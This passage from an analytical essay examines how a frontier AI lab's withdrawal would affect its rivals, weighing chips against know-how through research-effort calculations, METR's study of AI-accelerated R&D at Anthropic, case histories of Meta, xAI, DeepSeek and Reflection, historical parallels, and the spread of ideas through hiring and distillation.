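A single buyer would gain much more than each of three buyers, so extra chips would probably speed up the leader most if a close rival bought the whole lab.

All these gains have a limit that can be calculated without either conversion. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025. If a rival's compute were tripling every year, it would take just over three months to grow by a third. A rival that received a third more chips today, and stayed a third ahead of its old plan from then on, would therefore always have the compute it had expected to have about three months later. The extra chips could put it at most about three months ahead of its old schedule, however well it turned chips into ideas. It would probably gain less, because the chips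 would arrive without the researchers and discoveries that three more months would have brought.

This limit depends on how fast compute is growing. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, a third more chips would be worth up to five months. A lab with Parrack's 16% extra speed would reach the three-month limit after about a year and a half, so that extra speed would have to fade before then.

The three labs together might do less research than the four had done, even with all the chips in use. At 1.16 times their old speed, they would do about as much research as 3.5 of the old labs. They could make up more of the difference by hiring the departed lab's researchers. If each lab's research compute and research labor both rose by a third, its research effort F would also rise by a third, whatever the elasticity. But adding up labs this way counts every experiment as equally useful. Some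 of the four labs' experiments would have duplicated each other, while a lab with an unusual approach might have found something that three larger rivals would miss.

### When chips can do research too

All these calculations assume that new chips arrive without new researchers. That assumption becomes less accurate as AI systems take over research work, because a lab can use some of its chips to run them. Whitfill and Wu write research labor in that case as

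L = H + (A × K_inf) ÷ c

where H is human labor, K_inf is the compute for running AI researchers, and c is the compute that one of them needs. Better methods (a higher A) let the same chips run more of them.

In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, a third more chips raised research effort by 14% when all the researchers were human. If AI systems did half of the research labor, the same increase in chips would also add a sixth to total labor, and research effort would rise by 24%. If AI systems did all of it, effort would rise by the full 33%, because a shortage of people would no longer limit what a rival could do with a departing lab's chips.

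By late 2026 research was moving in this direction, at least at Anthropic. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts quantity and not quality. The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

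METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. But the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work.

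Other estimates had been lower. TheZvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. TheZvi also notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included, so rivals and outside forecasters could easily have missed it.

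Anthropic's staff thought AI helped them far more than METR's overall figure suggests. In informal polls in October, they estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup does not carry over to a whole company. Both figures could still be roughly right. In the production function, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying research labor by 12 multiplies research effort by only about 1.8, because the lab then has too few chips to test all its ideas. But the staff may also have overestimated their speedup.

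METR's finding is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0 in a lab that is short of chips, because AI researchers there could not have sped up progress unless compute also grew faster. The finding fits better with an elasticity between 0 and 1, or with a lab that had been short of labor. Anthropic was presumably still adding chips at its usual rate, and it had to use some of them to run the AI researchers, so the evidence does not show what labor could achieve without more compute. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and said its view of these limits had changed several times during the study.

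If AI does supply much more labor, chips become the scarcer input and each additional chip adds more to research. In the same example, a lab with twelve times the research labor would increase its effort by 30% if it received a third more chips, compared with 14% without the extra labor. A lab that withdrew in 2028 might therefore give its rivals a larger boost than one that withdrew in 2024, even if its chips made up the same share of the total.

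The size of the boost would depend on the rivals' own AI systems. If a rival's model needed twice as much compute to do the same research, the same chips would provide only half as much AI labor. A departing lab with the best research model could take an important advantage with it unless it sold the model or kept offering it to customers. Most of the work at Anthropic still depended on people. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

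Chips and a good model may also not be enough. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details might give others a roadmap. Anthropic also has commercial reasons for secrecy, but it evidently believes its competitors lack some useful knowledge about speeding up research with AI.

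Inherited chips could matter less if research done by AI allowed progress to accelerate on a fixed supply of compute. Whitfill and Wu find that, with an elasticity above 1, progress keeps accelerating if φ + λ is greater than 1, which is possible even when ideas get harder to find. With an elasticity below 1, φ alone must be greater than 1, which they find implausible because a fixed number of human researchers would then also have produced ever faster progress.

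Critics have replied that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments, a lab's effective research compute grows along with its AI labor, and progress could accelerate even with a low elasticity. This reply works if progress depends on effective research compute, but not if labs need experiments close to the size of their best models. In that case, labs would use the saved compute to make those models more powerful, and the number of such experiments would stay the same.

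If such an acceleration were possible, a rival could pull far ahead with the chips it already had. A departing lab's chips would still help. A third more compute would still put the rival at most about three months ahead of its schedule, but each of those months would represent more progress. At twice the earlier pace, a three-month gain would equal six months of progress at the earlier pace.

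## Has equipment or know-how been harder to replace?

Companies have generally found know-how harder to replace than equipment, although Meta acquired the know-how it lacked in about a year by spending billions. Meta and xAI fell behind despite having more chips than most rivals. The Chinese lab DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far fewer chips, but a shortage of suitable ones probably delayed its next major model. Losing scientists harmed German universities for decades, longer than losing buildings did.

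### Meta's year of rebuilding

Meta had no shortage of chips when it released two Llama 4 models on April 5, 2025. Six months earlier, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told investors that Meta was training the models on more than 100,000 H100s, a larger cluster than any he had seen reported elsewhere.

The models disappointed developers. Meta had advertised second place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, but it had earned that rank with an unreleased version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd. Meta also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, but never released it.

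A loss of know-how is a plausible explanation. By that spring, 11 of the 14 people who wrote Meta's first Llama paper had left the company. Meta's leaders evidently thought the problem was staffing, because they spent the summer hiring. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. The New York Times reported that Meta offered one of them, 24-year-old Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years.

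Wang's division released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, ten months after the Scale deal and a year after Llama 4. It scored 52 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several benchmarks into one score. At the time, the best models from Google and OpenAI scored 57, and Anthropic's best scored 53. Llama 4 Maverick, the stronger of the two models from 2025, scored 18.

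Meta said that its new methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Researchers estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, an average of about 2.5 times each year. At that pace, a tenfold gain would take about two and a half years. Meta could move faster because much of the know-how it needed already existed at other labs, and it had hired people who had it. But the tenfold figure is Meta's own, and Meta kept buying chips during the year, so know-how was not the only thing that changed.

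The $14.3 billion was about a fifth of what Meta spent on data centers and equipment in 2025, and with it Meta bought a share of a business as well as hiring its chief executive. Even so, Meta did not take the lead. On October 15, 2026, it released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-weight model that anyone can download, and called it the most capable American model of that kind. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that by Meta's own figures the model scored below the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line.

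### What xAI got out of its chips

xAI was even faster than Meta at building data centers. It finished Colossus 1 in 122 days, as Constantin notes. At Colossus 2, it installed about 200 megawatts of cooling in six months of 2025, and SemiAnalysis calculated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months for the same amount. By early November 2026, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center in the world, with the equivalent of about 1.11 million H100s, according to Epoch AI data reported in *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026).

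This approach worked for a while. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, less than two years after Musk started the company, and the model went to the top of LMArena. But xAI had expertise as well as chips, because Musk's co-founders included experienced researchers from DeepMind, Google and OpenAI.

By March 2026, nine of xAI's 11 co-founders other than Musk had left, according to Fortune (2026), and Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around". That spring Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had taken over as xAI's president, told staff in a memo that the company was "clearly behind". He also called the performance of its chips in training "embarrassingly low", according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.

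The usual measure of this performance is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), where a FLOP is a single calculation. It is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum that goes into calculations the model needs:

MFU = (calculations per token × tokens processed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak calculations per second per chip)

Training a model takes about six calculations per token (a word or part of a word) for each weight the model uses. Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, using 10,000 chips that can each do a quadrillion calculations per second.

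| MFU | Tokens processed per second | Length of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.7 million | 17 days |
| 20% | 3.3 million | 35 days |
| 11% | 1.8 million | 63 days |

Chips fall short of 100% utilization because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because runs stop when hardware fails. Engineers raise utilization by writing better kernels, overlapping communication with calculation and restarting failed runs quickly. They learn much of this by operating large clusters.

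The widely repeated 11% figure for xAI comes from The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, which relied on one person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. Business Insider had reported on the memo first, without giving a percentage. The figure covered only "recent weeks", when xAI had around 500,000 GPUs. At 11%, those GPUs would do as much useful work as about 137,500 GPUs at 40%.

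The comparison with 40% is weaker. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%, which does not mean they averaged 40%. Later accounts treated the remark as if it described a normal rate. Oladimeji (2026), in *Anthropic to Tap Entire Colossus 1 AI Compute Cluster*, wrote that competing firms reported roughly 40%. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, gave 43% for Meta and 46% for Google, but named no source for either.

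MFU also depends on how a lab trains. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Labs increasingly train them with 8-bit numbers, which double a chip's theoretical maximum speed without doubling its real speed. The AI infrastructure company Ceramic puts typical MFU at 40%, or 20% for mixtures of experts trained this way. DeepSeek has a reputation for using chips unusually well, yet its published figures for V3, its main model of December 2024, imply an MFU of about 17%. If xAI calculated its 11% on the same basis, DeepSeek's MFU was about 1.6 times as high as xAI's, whereas comparing xAI with the typical 40% would suggest a gap of 3.6 times.

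Idle chips may account for some of the rest. The Information points out that training comes in bursts, because researchers stop to study results before starting the next run. The New York Times reported that Colossus had used less than half its capacity during 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. If half the GPUs were also idle in the weeks the memo covers, and xAI included them in its figure, the busy ones were running at about 22%. xAI's problem would then have been partly a lack of projects and customers.

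Nicolls's own description still suggests that the problem was real, and solving it could save a lot of time. Under the Institute for Progress's conversion of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, a lab that raised its MFU by a factor of 1.6 to 3.6 would gain two to six months, while one that added a third more chips would gain only 1.3. Engineers from a departing lab could therefore help SpaceXAI more than the lab's chips would, at least until SpaceXAI fixed the problem.

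SpaceX tried to buy expertise too. Some xAI staff preferred Claude to Grok for programming, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). In April SpaceX made a conditional $60 billion offer for Cursor, a startup that makes an AI coding tool, and would reportedly owe it $10 billion if the purchase fell through. The offer was for Cursor's customers and data as well as its engineers, so the price does not measure the value of the know-how alone.

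This had not closed the gap by late 2026. IBTimes UK reports that in August Musk temporarily renamed a chat group for hundreds of engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", and that in November Nicolls told staff they were falling behind Anthropic. By then SpaceX was renting all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

xAI is not a clean test of chips without know-how. The co-founders may have left because the company was already struggling, and repeated reorganizations could have slowed even a team that knew what to do. SpaceXAI also remains one of the few companies that can train very large models at all. But it had one of the largest clusters in the world, and its own managers did not think that more chips were what it needed most.

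### DeepSeek's shortage of chips

DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer and mostly hired young graduates of Chinese universities. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

DeepSeek's engineers used their chips efficiently. They trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with US export rules. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta had released five months earlier. V3 still beat the Llama model on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published.

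Much of the saving came from the design. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion of its weights. DeepSeek's engineers also worked around the slow connections, using know-how to replace equipment they could not buy. They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and arranged the work so that data traveled between chips while other calculations continued.

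In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. It matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests in mathematics and programming, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. The often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million covers only V3's final run, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, and leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the export restrictions, so DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with the American labs.

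DeepSeek took much longer over its next major model. It released improved versions of V3 during 2025 but did not release V4 until April 2026, 16 months after V3. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the company had failed to complete a training run on them even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

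When DeepSeek released V4, it estimated that the model trailed the best closed models by three to six months. It also told customers that a shortage of high-end computing capacity limited how many requests the larger version could handle. It expected to cut that version's price substantially once Huawei shipped new systems later in the year.

The delay suggests that skill can make up for missing chips only to a point. DeepSeek's skill did not make Huawei's chips ready for a large training run, and the company still needed hardware to serve customers. But chip problems may not explain the whole 16-month delay. Liang was reportedly dissatisfied with earlier results, and DeepSeek also had to develop the new design.

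A shortage of chips slowed DeepSeek, but by October 2026 it was competing with far richer companies again. Its V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ahead of Meta's new open model. A single test is weak evidence of a model's overall quality, and Chinese labs may owe part of their success to distillation from American models.

### A startup with experienced founders

A well-funded group of experts can also start from scratch. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection AI in 2024. It has raised about $4.7 billion, and in the summer of 2026 it signed contracts worth more than $7 billion for chips from SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reports that some of the computing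 capacity is at Colossus 2.

Reflection announced its first open model, Beam, on October 5, 2026, and released the weights 11 days later. Beam has 501 billion weights and uses 23 billion for each token. For its reinforcement learning, Reflection ran about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). If a GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, this stage alone used about six times as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3 from start to finish.

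| Model | Developer | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 90.6 | 74.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 88.3 | not given |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 81.0 | 44.0 |
| Beam | Reflection | 80.1 | 44.4 |

Reflection published Beam's scores itself, and nobody had checked them independently when it announced the model. Reflection also estimates that Beam needs a quarter to a third as much compute as GLM 5.2 to answer hard reasoning questions. Help Net Security cautions that the formula behind this estimate leaves out several real costs.

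Reflection released Beam more than two years after its founding, but it first worked on coding tools. In October 2025, it raised $2 billion and announced its plan to build open frontier models, so its first model took about a year. Meta took about as long. Both companies produced respectable models that did not lead the field. Reflection still needed chips despite its founders' experience. It said that Beam's scores were still rising when the reinforcement learning run ended, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

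### Scientists and buildings in Nazi Germany

All these companies chose their own staff and chips, so it is difficult to separate cause from effect. A lab might lose researchers because it was already weak. Economists prefer cases where outsiders took away one input, such as staff or equipment, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, studied the loss of both scientists and buildings at German and Austrian universities. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars, including roughly 15% of the scientists in physics, chemistry and mathematics. Departments' losses ranged from none to more than half of their staff, depending mainly on how many Jewish scientists they had employed. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed some university buildings. The bombers could not aim accurately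 enough to target particular departments, so the damage to each was largely a matter of chance.

Waldinger collected each department's publications over several decades and counted how often other scientists cited them. He then tested separately whether output fell more in departments that had lost more scientists and in those that had lost more of their buildings. He assumed that without these losses, output would have changed similarly across departments.

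In the short run, losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced it by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ from the average. If the average department published 100 papers and the standard deviation was 50, a department would publish 10 fewer papers after losing the scientists and 2.5 fewer after losing the buildings and equipment.

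Bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980, nearly half a century after the dismissals. Losing the most eminent scientists did the most harm. Departments without them probably found it harder to attract good successors, who would later have attracted others.

We cannot apply the four-to-one ratio to AI labs, because an AI researcher without chips can test very little, while a mathematician who loses an office can work at home. The labs' budgets are also very different from those of a university department in the 1930s. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $26 billion a year on compute for research and training. If its 5,300 employees cost an average of $1 million each a year, which is only a guess, it was spending about five times as much on this compute as on people.

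If the elasticity of substitution is 1 and a lab buys the cheapest effective mix of chips and staff, each input's weight in research equals its share of spending. Losing 10% of the chips would then reduce research effort by about 8%, and losing 10% of the staff would reduce it by about 2%. This is roughly the reverse of Waldinger's result. However, the calculation treats all employees as interchangeable, and Meta's offer of $250 million to one researcher suggests that it does not see them that way.

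Waldinger's finding about how long the effects lasted probably applies better. A lab that lost 10% of its chips while its compute was tripling every year would regain its earlier level of compute in about five weeks, but no similar process automatically replaces an eminent researcher.

Germany's universities suffered for decades, but many of the dismissed scientists found work abroad, and American chemistry gained. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared chemical fields in which émigrés to the United States had worked with fields of other German chemists. Patents by American inventors rose 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others, mainly because the émigrés attracted new researchers to those fields.

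### What weapons designers could not write down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined what happens when experts stop working altogether. They drew on interviews with current and retired designers, mainly from the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore. The physics of nuclear weapons was widely known, and each laboratory had detailed records and computer programs, but the designers said this was not enough.

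Nuclear weapons designers used computer programs that could only approximate an explosion, so they had to judge when to trust the results. They learned to do this over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with real tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and the designers retired, some of this knowledge would disappear, a possibility they called "uninvention". A later generation could recover it, but only by doing much of the work again.

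AI researchers make a similar judgment when they predict whether a method that worked in a small experiment will also work in a training run a thousand times larger. They learn how reliable their predictions are by doing large runs. Researchers at a lab that paused for several years would get no such practice, and their existing knowledge would become less useful as hardware and methods changed.

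MacKenzie and Spinardi also used the history of other countries' weapons programs. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists did not test their copy until August 1949. Los Alamos had designed the original in a little over two years. Britain had sent its own scientists to Los Alamos during the war, decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and tested one in October 1952.

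A shortage of material explains much of the delay, so these dates are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they look. The first Soviet production reactor started only in 1948, and Britain had its first plutonium in 1952, months before its test. Both countries exploded a bomb soon after they had enough plutonium, so equipment was probably the binding constraint for them.

Better evidence comes from Fogbank, the code name for a material the United States used in some of its warheads. The country stopped making Fogbank around 1989 and needed more about a decade later. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process remained and that nearly all the experts had retired or left. The delay lasted at least a year and cost an extra $69 million.

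Los Alamos later attributed part of the difficulty to an impurity in the original raw material. The impurity turned out to be essential, and the new factory's better cleaning process removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that it mattered, so even complete notes from them would have left it out. AI labs could have similar gaps in what they know. A recipe for mixing training data might work partly because of a filter that nobody remembers adding, and a rival that hired the researchers without getting the code would not have the filter.

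### When the experts are looking for work

A departing lab's rivals would be in a better position than most of these organizations. German universities could not rehire the people they had lost, and the Fogbank experts had retired. If most of a closed lab's researchers wanted to continue and joined its competitors, the competitors would gain researchers and the chips for them to use at the same time.

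The strongest rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would also need less help than Meta did in 2025 because they already know how to train a frontier model. If Anthropic closed, they would lack only the know-how particular to Anthropic, and replacing that would probably take them less than a year. SpaceXAI is closer to Meta's position and might gain the most from hiring Anthropic's former staff, but it could struggle to keep them, since xAI's own co-founders left.

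Anthropic's researchers would have to work with a new employer's code and cluster, and contracts and trade secret law would restrict what they could tell their new colleagues. A rival that hired a large group together would also have to decide how much of its own work to hand over to them. When Meta faced this decision, it started a new division.

Meta, DeepSeek and Reflection were also mostly catching up with other labs. If OpenAI had closed in 2023, before it built o1, Meta could still have hired OpenAI's researchers, but they could not have taught Meta methods they had not yet discovered.

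## How quickly do a leader's ideas reach its rivals, and what would stop reaching them?

Rivals have often matched a leading lab's advances within two to eight months. If the lab stopped, its existing methods would keep spreading, some perhaps faster. But rivals would lose the discoveries it would have made later, and rivals that train their models on its models' answers would need another model to learn from.

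### How ideas leave a lab

Sometimes a lab publishes its methods. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. The leading American labs now disclose little about how they train their best models. Chinese labs still publish detailed technical reports, and American researchers recognize innovations in them, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. American labs can use that work, so followers' ideas also reach leaders.

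Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that a lab's secret about training often fits into a few sentences. A rival can learn from them which experiment to run, but it still needs people who can run the experiment and judge the result. That skill may take years of practice, as it did for nuclear weapons designers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have people with this skill, so they could probably learn more from one new hire than a startup could.

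Rivals can also study a finished product and work out how its maker built it. Sometimes just knowing that an approach works helps them. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners attempted with more confidence once somebody had run it.

Some knowledge spreads through suppliers. According to ChinaTalk, labs pay high prices for new training data and practice environments, which the sellers often offer more widely a few months later for much less. If a follower can buy the same environment for a tenth of the price, it can spend the savings on chips.

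Rivals can also steal ideas they cannot buy. Toner describes how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and copied details of the company's methods. In January 2026, a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, was found guilty of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's chips. That spring, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. The weights of a top model would be even more valuable, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) believes well-resourced state hackers can already steal them.

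Microsoft has a legal right to some of OpenAI's work. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its license to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products" runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* gives the same terms. A 2025 agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's research, meaning its confidential methods for developing models. According to notes by the computing engineer Glenn Lockwood, those rights were to last until 2030 or until a panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. It is unclear whether those research rights survived the April amendment.

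The 2025 agreement did not count model designs, weights or the code for running models as research, and Microsoft kept separate rights to them. If OpenAI closed, Microsoft might still have OpenAI's finished models and plenty of chips to run them on, but not necessarily the methods for building better ones.

### How long copying takes

In late 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier programs. DeepMind had revealed little about how it worked, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, according to Epoch AI. The team could build on decades of earlier research on the problem.

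The reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 are a closer comparison because several came from frontier labs. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024.

| Rival model | Developer | First public version | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 3.2 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 17, 2025 | 5.2 |
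| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 5.4 |

DeepSeek, the lab with the fewest chips, was the first rival to follow o1 with a reasoning model. Its full model, R1, may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess. Rivals' lags behind o1 probably understate how long it takes to develop such a model from scratch. The press had been reporting on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023, so some rivals may have started before they saw o1.

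A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need time to match the leader. If the method requires a new three-month training run, for example, the leader has those three months to improve further. The follower also has to find out what works on its own models. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has evidently not freed them from doing research.

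Estimates for whole models are similar. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Estimates are slightly shorter for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In September 2026, Mozilla put their lag at three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, gave the same range in Fast Company Middle East, citing Epoch AI's work. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimates for the two groups cover many of the same models.

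### Looking backward and looking forward

A lag of seven months can mean two things. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes between a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, and a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. If both improve at steady rates, then

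backward-looking gap = difference in scores ÷ the leader's rate of improvement

forward-looking gap = difference in scores ÷ the follower's rate of improvement

Suppose a follower is 6 points behind on some scale. The leader has been gaining 18 points a year, so it passed the follower's present level four months ago. If the follower gains only 12 points a year, it will need six months to reach the leader's present level.

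scaling01 applied this to Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score and takes their difficulty into account. On this index scaling01 estimated Kimi K3 at 155.5, between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. The backward-looking gap was therefore about five months.

Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. scaling01 estimated its score at 161 and projected that Chinese models would reach that level in March 2027 if they stayed on trend, 11 months after the announcement. The 90% interval ran from about 9 to 14 months. Mythos Preview did not change the backward-looking gap, which depends only on when American models passed 155.5.

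The measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of test. On Artificial Analysis's index, Kimi K3 trailed by less than two months. scaling01 trusts that result less because more than half of the index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, which labs can train for directly.

If a leader stopped, the forward-looking gap would be the better guide to when rivals would match its last model. But such projections assume that followers will keep improving at their usual pace, which may depend partly on following the leader.

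Release dates understate the lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. Even then, only selected organizations could use it. Fable 5, a model with almost the same estimated score, became available on June 9. scaling01 projected that Moonshot, which was improving faster than Chinese labs as a group, would reach the Mythos level around December 23.

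| Starting point | Time until Moonshot's projected date |
|---|---|
| Staff at Anthropic have access to Mythos Preview | About 10 months |
| Anthropic announces it | About 8½ months |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public | About 6½ months |

The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, so 10 months could be too high. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual estimate of seven months, because American labs often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. A lab that stopped might never release its latest model, so rivals could overtake everything it had sold and still be behind what its researchers had built.

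### What distillation is worth

Chinese labs have narrowed the American lead through distillation, which saves them much of the compute that reinforcement learning requires. On a hard problem, for example, a lab might need 100 attempts to get one good training example from its own model, but only two from a stronger model. American companies now use more than half of their compute for methods like reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

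*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, explains that a stronger model can also invent practice tasks, remove errors from training data, and grade another model's attempts. Grading is valuable for difficult jobs, such as translating a large program into another programming language, where a weak model could not tell whether the result was right.

Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months of 2026, and attributed about 151 million of them to Alibaba. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents and concluded that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry.

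IFP's estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of a 13-month American lead rests partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek had R1 produce 800,000 examples and used them to train smaller models. One small model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test. Epoch AI compared R1 with students of different sizes:

| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
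|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The large student came close to its teacher, but the smallest retained much less. To estimate the compute saved, Epoch AI looked at how much more compute other models had needed in basic training to reach the same scores. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Epoch AI tentatively suggests a several-fold saving across a broad range of skills. If "several-fold" means three to six times, IFP's method of converting compute into months gives five to eight months, which is consistent with IFP's own figure of 6.5 months.

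But the R1 students learned from DeepSeek's full reasoning, and a lab that copies Claude sees much less of Claude's reasoning. Nobody has directly measured the effect of copying on a frontier model. According to CNAS, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that only the Chinese labs and American companies have.

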